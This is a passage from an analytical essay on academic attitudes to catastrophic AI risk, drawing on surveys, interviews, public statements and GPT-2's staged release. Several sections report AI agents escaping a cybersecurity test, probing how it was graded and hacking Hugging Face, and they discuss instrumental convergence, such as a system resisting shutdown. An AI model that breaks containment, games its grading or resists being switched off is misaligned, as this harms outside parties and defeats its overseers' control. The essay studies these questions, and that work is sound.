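Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if it may actually be zero and further research could settle the question. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophe from an AI system with the wrong goals is by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

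They also object to putting a probability on such a catastrophe and multiplying it by the damage. If AI has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is eight million, which would make almost any other problem in computer science look minor. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no precise model to work from, so their estimates often differ by a factor of 1,000, and the calculation is little help in deciding how much attention the risk deserves.

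The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance much faster, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had used nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but forecasters disagree about that too. The middle half of estimates on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at between 16% and 40%. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but thinks the difference is one of degree. It also points out that in early 2020 some people dismissed the coronavirus as too speculative to worry about, because nobody had yet proved that it would spread as easily outside China. The group admits that some scares came to nothing, but it is right that being very uncertain whether something is dangerous is not a reason to act as if it were safe.

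The asteroid example also weakens the case for ignoring speculative risks, because astronomers settled the question by studying the asteroid. If research could show that the risk from AI is zero, some scholars have a reason to do it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes ways to make such work easier to check, including openness about methods, deliberate attempts to break a system, and regular reviews of how uncertain the researchers are.

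An incident in July 2026 has since tested some of the claims. OpenAI's agents got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, 2026). Hundreds of agents took part, trying to find out how the test was graded (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). Alexander Barry of Epoch AI wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and benchmarks had led the group to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack.

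So at least one claim about dangerous abilities was specific enough to test, and it turned out to be right. The incident is also evidence that agents will sometimes break out of a test and attack outsiders when their developer did not intend it. But people found out and regained control, so it provides little evidence about whether a future system could keep control permanently. Someone who doubts that a system could do so can still ask for better evidence, but can no longer say that every warning about AI escaping control is untestable.

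### Will slow institutions prevent a catastrophe?

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will arrive over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean harmless or unimportant. Their main argument was about speed. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from adopting those products. A laboratory can invent quickly while hospitals, courts and factories take years to change how they work.

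Their evidence came largely from uses where mistakes can do serious harm. They had compiled about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do or experience, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason for caution is that a complex model can do well in testing and fail in practice. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each step had to be safe on real roads.

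On this view, institutions have time to notice problems and respond, and people can control AI through audits and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor thought "superintelligence", as usually described, was an incoherent idea. They argued that the power to change one's surroundings is what matters, and that people who use AI gain it too. They warned that drastic measures against a superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They still wanted policymakers to reduce uncertainty about the risks and make society more resilient to catastrophe. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument against drastic measures doesn't cover laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

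The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may be slow to install a sepsis tool. AI companies can adopt their own models immediately and use them to build better ones. The group expected this to produce, within two to ten years, systems far more capable than those Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

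Slow adoption is also little protection against people who want to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Their optimism about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that defenders made good use of them although anyone could download them. For biology, they recommend measures like better screening of orders for synthetic material. They think restrictions on models would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are not far behind the best.

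The Hugging Face break-in challenged Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. In 2025 they had expected AI's risks to come mainly from deployment, but the agents that broke in were still being tested, so slow-moving hospitals and regulators could not have stopped them. In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

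Kapoor and Narayanan still hold the theory. They think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is somewhat reassuring, but the record would not include incidents that agents had hidden well. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but they think companies and researchers need to invest in better methods for more capable agents. Their revised view still counts against treating every rogue agent as the start of a catastrophe, but it also gives computer scientists a good reason to work on controlling AI.

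### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the ambition to build general AI to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, supporters of general AI use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to evade accountability, while building systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to stick to defined tasks. They do not claim that general AI would be safe, and many people who fear extinction would also prefer that nobody built it.

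Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that luck and incentives can lead a field to adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of comparing their technology to the dangers of the nuclear age while using speculative existential risks and the supposed arms race as a pretext for discarding the strict safety thresholds that era produced.

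*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from harm AI is causing now. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies and politicians towards future problems. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it increases investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives signed a well-known statement about extinction, but so did many academics and others with no product to sell. The gap in the argument is real, although Swoboda and colleagues are not neutral, since Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

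In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied how people respond to warnings that AI could end in catastrophe. According to the University of Zurich, people who saw such warnings remained aware of present threats. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying that the 10,800 participants consistently prioritized problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

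This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of harm, but it is weaker evidence about universities, because worrying about two problems is easier than working on both. A doctoral student who spends four years on deceptive AI cannot spend them on discrimination in hiring software, and a grant panel has a fixed budget. A better test for academics would be whether papers on discrimination or surveillance became scarcer at conferences where safety papers multiplied. Some work serves both purposes, however. Better auditing methods could reveal both unfair treatment of job applicants and an AI system's attempts to escape a test.

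### Five researchers at the University of Washington

Academics' views on catastrophic risk range from fear to dismissal, with many positions in between. After OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their agents had hacked outside organisations, UW News' *Q&A* (2026) asked five University of Washington researchers how alarming they found the news.

Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, was somewhat alarmed by companies building complex, connected systems with few standard safeguards and little auditing, but not by the hypothetical danger of a humanlike AI running out of control. She thought the results would not surprise security experts and that people were sensationalising them as AI risk. Noah Smith, the university's vice provost for AI, said that outsiders did not know enough about "the cage the beast was in". The hacks might show an important new capability without showing the broader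 risk that people inferred from them, since much depended on the agents' tools and access.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, was a little suspicious of the timing and wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to seem as frightening as Anthropic's, but he still found the behaviour concerning. Aylin Caliskan of the Information School said people should expect unforeseen exploits by default when a complex system has tools to interact with other complex systems.

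Chirag Shah, also of the Information School, half agreed with Gebru that the big laboratories were creating a scare to distract people from real problems, but he also agreed with Hinton's warnings about security threats. He thought hacks could be more devastating than AI's other harms, and that people might not have time to react or reverse the damage.

Emily Bender of the same university took a firmer position two months later, when Anthropic made its stock market debut. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), she said regulators should pay attention to "the real harms", including damage to the environment, workers, education and health care. The views of a handful of researchers at one university cannot show how common these opinions are. But Shah's answer shows that a scholar can share the suspicion of AI companies and still take severe risks seriously.

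### If the sceptics are right

If catastrophic risk from general AI is too vague, too unlikely or too much of a distraction to deserve scholars' time, curiosity and career incentives aren't needed to explain why few of them study it, just as they aren't needed to explain why chemists don't study alchemy. The builders of ACT-R, who published nothing about the safety of general AI, would then have been right to concentrate on psychology.

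Studying present harms instead of extinction may be a sound choice, but that would not excuse scholars who study neither. Almost all the influential papers that Birhane and colleagues studied left out present harms such as surveillance and deepfakes too. Careers and funding might still explain why so many influential authors ignored harms that critics of extinction talk consider urgent.

Scholars can also be right to ignore a danger they have never thought about. A researcher who is only following the habits of the field may publish the same kind of work as one who has read the arguments and rejected them. The sceptics' view can also help explain what academics do even if it is wrong. A professor who sincerely but wrongly believes that the risk is negligible will ignore it even with tenure and plenty of money, and only better evidence or arguments are likely to change that.

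## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' views

A professor who ignores catastrophic risk may be following the ideals of open science, protecting a career, or sincerely judging the risk to be small. Each explanation predicts different answers in surveys and interviews. If academic ideals matter, university researchers should want to share more of their work than company researchers do. If careers matter, researchers should be more worried in private than their publications and public statements suggest. If judgement matters, people who know the arguments about catastrophe well should worry less than people who barely know them.

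Even clear results would leave some doubt. Many company researchers trained at universities and may have kept academic ideals. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it, so few of the best-informed people may be neutral. Most researchers invited to take a survey don't respond.

### Sharing and review

The most direct comparison of academics' and company researchers' views on openness comes from a 2019 survey. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages at the time, so what to publish was a topical question.

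Each person rated three of seven parts of a research project, such as the code or the training data, on a six-point scale that ran up to "it must be shared every time". That answer was chosen by 84% for a high-level description of the methods, but by only 22% for the trained model. On average, the respondents, who had built these systems, thought that researchers should feel encouraged but not obliged to share code, data and models.

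Among respondents, 59% also agreed that companies, governments and universities should seriously discuss the ethics of potentially harmful work before publishing it, although only 20% agreed strongly. Some who agreed might still be unwilling to delay their own papers for such a discussion.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and company researchers on sharing. This is some evidence against the idea that university ideals make academics unusually attached to openness. But each person rated only three of the seven parts, so about 225 people rated each one, and the survey could easily have missed a moderate gap between the two groups. Company laboratories also published more of their best work in 2019 than they do now, so their researchers had less reason to defend secrecy then.

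A team at University College London did find a gap on a different question, whether AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of the industry researchers surveyed thought they should, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from the original creators. The academics may have favoured restriction over openness here because they see the issue as one of consent or credit, which scientists also care about.

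In the 2019 survey, 68% of the researchers wanted the field to give safety more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016 and 69% in another in 2022. But the 2019 questionnaire described safety broadly, as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends, and a researcher could easily support that without ever having thought about extinction. The governance problems that respondents rated most important included bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars and mass surveillance. They gave less weight than the American public did to making sure AI systems share human values.

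### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran the largest survey to ask about extinction. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals responded, about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 invited. The results appeared in a journal in 2025.

One group of respondents was asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause may have raised the estimates by making the outcome easier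 to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Most respondents, 68%, thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts also asked 774 of them when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is probably due mostly to the wording of the questions. The two dates were also 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before. Answers this unstable are a poor guide to timing,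 but they do show that many researchers would not rule out a catastrophe.

These results predate many of the abilities that researchers were trying to predict, but people still use them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of the race between AI companies, cites the medians of 5% to 10% but follows the AI Futures Project in using 75% as its main estimate of the chance of catastrophe if companies race at full speed. The two figures are not directly comparable, since only the second assumes a race. Even so, a small group of specialists seems far more worried than most published researchers.

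Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the AI Impacts questionnaire. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which some researchers do not expect. If many sceptics also declined for this reason, the survey overstates how worried the field was.

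In the survey's favour, the invitation described it as being about progress in AI, which gave people who feared extinction no special reason to reply. It is also possible to work out how much difference a bias of this kind would make. Suppose that a share *s* of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and that such people were *k* times as likely as others to respond. Then:

share of everyone invited = s / (s + k(1 − s))

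If 40% of respondents were this worried and worried people were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be 25%, which is lower but still a substantial minority. If they were one and a half times as likely, it would be about 31%. If sceptics were more likely to respond, the true share would be above 40%.

The UCL team instead asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. The team reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the existential threat was not prominent in the answers. The blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) puts the share who named it at 3%, but its title exaggerates because the question asked for only one worry.

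Both surveys could be right. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the greater worry, because misinformation is already happening. More than half of the AI Impacts respondents thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open question is probably the better guide to what academics will work on, because it shows what they think of without prompting. A 5% chance of extinction that researchers consider only when filling in a survey is unlikely to affect which project they choose next.

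Many researchers also doubted that general AI was coming soon. In a survey of 475 people, published in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. Someone who believed that could reasonably leave the dangers of general AI to a later generation.

Studies of people who specialise in AI risk give more alarming results. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the wider community. According to MIT Sloan, whose researchers took part in the study, the experts rated catastrophic risks far above the level that standard safety thresholds allow. However, these experts are not a sample of university computer scientists.

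Researchers may have become more concerned since the UCL survey. In its results, which Tech Brew reported in 2025, four in ten researchers disagreed that people should develop AI as fast as possible, and 29% agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Wanting to slow down is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed, so the newer result looks like a real increase in concern. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, and the increase may have been concentrated in companies or universities.

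### Do the best informed worry least?

If academics ignore catastrophic risk because they have examined and rejected the arguments for it, they should be able to describe those arguments. They had a chance to do so in 2022, when Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented standard arguments for existential risk, and asked each one to respond.

Severin Field later used a language model to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the interviews, and turned the most common into nine statements for a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Some of the statements were that general AI is too far away to worry about, that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. The nine concern whether the danger is real and how urgent it is. The argument that the knowledge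 is worth the risk is not among them, though one would expect to hear it if curiosity were the main reason for ignoring danger. There is also no statement about careers, but people seldom volunteer that they are protecting their careers.

Gates also noticed that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing, so a philosopher's argument may not persuade them even if it is sound.

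Field emailed his questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. Field defined general AI as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows average agreement with six of the statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
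|---|---|---|---|
| General AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

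Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. Academics were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, the opposite of what one would expect if university life made people complacent. But the industry averages appear to come from only 14 people, so replacing a couple of them could have reversed the order.

The safety researchers answered differently from the other respondents, but there were very few of them. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably seven. Most had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship programme on AI safety, which also funded the survey. Their answers show what people in that programme thought, but little about the views of safety researchers elsewhere.

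Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention even if some people exaggerate it, but the overlap suggests that agreeing that "researchers should be concerned" is a weak commitment.

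Field also asked how familiar respondents were with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the argument that a system could resist its makers without anyone having intended it to. Among academics, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, compared with 30% for the alignment problem, the general difficulty of getting AI to pursue what people want. So most of the academics knew that the debate existed but had not studied one of its main arguments.

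Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to worry more. Of those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought they could always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. In the 2019 survey, too, researchers who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support pre-publication review.

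This is the reverse of what the judgement explanation predicts, but it does not show that learning the arguments makes people worried, or that the arguments are right. People who were already worried may have read more about them. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They had probably thought about the question more than almost anyone in the AI Impacts survey, but many had made it their career because they were worried.

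In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, including an account of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from a term of study. Still, the experiment suggests that giving sceptics an article will not change many minds.

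Knowing the technical terms is also an imperfect measure of a researcher's judgement. An engineer can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without learning its inventor's vocabulary, and a researcher who thinks general AI is a century away may feel just as justified in skipping the literature on controlling it. But that decision would depend on a forecast of when general AI will arrive, and a researcher who made the forecast years ago should check it again.

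### Academics and companies on self-improving AI

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" divides academics from company researchers more clearly than any question about openness. In this scenario, AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones more quickly, until progress no longer depends on people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss this in August and September 2025, and interviewed the 25 who accepted. Nine were academics, 11 were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

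By the interviewers' count, 20 of the 25 participants regarded the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites one of the study's charts as showing that 14 of the 25 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Such counts depend on someone's judgment of which answers in an hour-long, open-ended interview count as "severe". A language model sorted the transcripts into categories for the charts, while Field alone identified the broader themes. The interviewers found ten of the 25 through personal recommendations or their own professional contacts, so the proportions do not describe the wider research community.

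The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from better programming tools to automated research. Academics more often expected that automating research would first require a fundamental breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

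The company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. Some academics had hardly considered it. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another participant, who worked at an AI company, said people at universities could not talk about it for fear of losing funding. That is weaker evidence for the career explanation than the same claim would be from a professor who had lost a grant. The student's remark is stronger evidence, because students depend on the good opinion of the people who might ridicule them.

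A professor gave a different explanation, saying that scepticism is part of academic culture and that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". This is close to Merton's organised scepticism, though habitual criticism is not the same as suspending judgement. The ideals of science may still affect how academics treat catastrophic risk, by making them doubt large claims about the future rather than insist on openness.

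An academic AI researcher gives a similar account in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Earlier AI researchers had promised far more than they could deliver, and the field's reputation suffered in the periods of disappointment known as "AI winters". Academics responded by emphasising rigorous present results over predictions, and grew averse to speculating about the distant future. Their caution protected the field's credibility, and so their own careers, but it was also sound scientific practice, so it is very hard to say whether career incentives or scientific ideals produced it.

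Company researchers had their own reasons to believe in rapid progress. They could use new models before anyone else and had watched earlier objections fail. Some participants pointed out that people who expected an intelligence explosion were also more likely to leave a university for a company. Companies also have to impress investors, which rewards bold predictions much as peer review rewards doubt. It was sensible for professors to discount company forecasts for that reason, unless they did so so heavily that no evidence from a company could change their minds.

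Events have since weakened one part of the academics' case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in 2026 that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that this was "starting to happen across the industry". That does not settle whether the process will lead to an explosion. But *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* found in November 2026 that academics were only a bit more cautious than others about the future, and that it had become very hard to find a task that AI researchers were sure AI could not do soon. Some readily agreed that AI would soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but they "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

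Those researchers' behavior is hard to explain. They do not consider general AI remote, and they are willing to say so to a colleague. They may think that it will turn out well, that nothing they do will make a difference, or they may not have connected the belief with their own work, as Bengio says he failed to do for years.

### Private views and public acts

The career explanation implies that researchers hold beliefs they are unwilling to act on in public. In 2023, about 40% of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while very few papers at the leading conferences were about AI safety. This gap between belief and work doesn't show that researchers were hiding their views, since plenty of scientists worry about climate change and study something else. To show that careers are responsible, someone would have to find researchers who wanted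 to work on catastrophe and chose not to because it would hurt their careers.

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then, a professor who expressed this worry had respected colleagues who agreed. Signing did not require anyone to stop a project, withhold a paper or change fields, so the statement is better evidence that researchers were worried than that they were holding back their work.

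In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It had 1,171 signatories at first and 1,386 by mid-September, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A university team deciding whether to delay a paper faces the same problem.

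Fortune (2026) described the joint statement's wording as careful and slightly vague. Some signatories would have gone further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted companies to coordinate to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A joint statement usually contains only what the more cautious signatories will accept, so it can understate what the others believe.

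Jacob Coxon made a stronger claim about private opinion when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed with him. The career explanation predicts this gap between private and public statements, but here it appears in companies, where Field and colleagues found the most open discussion. Company researchers may talk freely with one another but still be guarded with the public. Academics seem to have the reverse problem, since tenured professors can say almost anything to a newspaper but may be ridiculed by their colleagues.

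Some scholars now publish on the subject that the doctoral student was nervous about. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a September 2026 working paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy jointly published. Both organisations specialise in such questions, so their researchers do not have to persuade a sceptical computer science department that the topic is respectable. The paper suggests that specialist organisations accept the topic, but it does not show that the wider field does.

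In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, well-known professors who have little reason to worry about getting hired. That fits the career explanation, although organisers also seek out famous names and newspapers mention them first. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the same fear cannot have motivated them all. Criticising a company was also easier for academics than criticising work in their own departments.

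Researchers can be much bolder when the issue is specific. In the 2019 survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. If their own organisation took up such work, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Such predictions are unreliable, but in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees did sign a petition against Project Maven, which used AI for the American military, and Google did not renew the contract. The employees knew which project they objected to, who could end it and what they were asking for. A computer scientist worried about general AI often knows none of these, because the danger depends on the combined work of thousands of people.

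Opinion surveys rarely ask what would turn concern into action. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests asking company researchers this question in a survey. The survey would accompany a conditional pledge, in which researchers promise to take a step that requires personal sacrifice to slow the work, but only once enough others have promised the same. A version for academics could ask how many rival laboratories would have to accept a three-month review before a team would accept one too. If most teams would accept a review provided their rivals did too, fear of losing priority would explain their haste better than a belief that openness is always right.

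### Which predictions survive

The only survey that directly tested the prediction about openness found little support for it, though the survey was small and is now seven years old. Both academics and company researchers wanted to share methods more than models, and most accepted some review before publication. Academics were more suspicious of dramatic forecasts than company researchers were, partly because of the ideals of science and concern for its reputation.

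The career explanation has some support in the accounts of the student who feared ridicule and the company researcher who described colleagues' private fears. Neither the surveys nor the interviews measured how much those pressures changed anyone's work. They also didn't compare people with and without tenure, which is the most important comparison.

The prediction that better-informed people would worry less failed wherever researchers tested it. This weakens the claim that most academics have considered the arguments and rejected them, because most of the academics in Field's study did not know one of the main arguments. The findings do not show whether the worried minority is right. Some sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, clearly know the subject well, but a few dozen people like them would barely affect an average.

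Familiarity and concern probably strengthen each other. A student who reads about instrumental convergence may become uneasy and read more as a result. A single survey cannot show which usually comes first, but researchers could find out by asking the same few hundred doctoral students every year what they have read and how worried they are. If reading usually came before worry, ignorance would be part of the reason academics pay so little attention to catastrophe. If worry usually came first, courses on AI safety would mostly attract students who were already convinced. A university with more applicants than places on such a course could find out faster by admitting students at random and, a year later, comparing them with those it turned away.

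## Whether withholding or staging a release works

Most researchers in the 2019 survey supported some discussion of harm before publication, and OpenAI was trying this kind of caution at the time. It announced its language model GPT-2 in February but did not release the full version until November. Other developers have since restricted far more capable systems. Academics cannot check or build on a model they cannot access, so a delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time productively.

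### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, so it could continue almost any passage a user typed. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) reported that the model had learned from 8 million web pages and could stay coherent for a page or more. OpenAI released a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

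OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as misleading news, spam and impersonation. It admitted that it was not sure withholding it was right, and that some other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do. It also expected that researchers would eventually need rules about publication, and offered GPT-2 as a test case. These dangers fell far short of catastrophe, so the episode is better evidence about delay as a method than about threats to human survival.

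In May OpenAI settled on a staged release. The table gives each version's number of parameters (weights) and the average credibility score that respondents in a Cornell University survey gave its writing.

| Public release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

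Meanwhile OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected partners, four of which it named in August. Cornell was studying whether people fell for machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was looking for bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether software could recognise its writing. In one group of readers Cornell tested, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped to select GPT-2's articles.

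OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with code and weights, on 5 November 2019, 264 days after announcing it (Synced, 2019). By then the Middlebury researchers had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but did not think this was good enough to use alone. If 1% of a million articles were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would catch 9,500 fakes and wrongly flag 49,500 human-written articles. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, which in this example would cut the wrongly flagged articles to 990.

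OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. This was weak evidence that the full model was safe, because the public had only had the smaller versions. The credibility scores were more useful, and OpenAI needed the delay to compare them. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more convincing than text from the version already public, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for being more willing to release the full model.

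### What academics made of it

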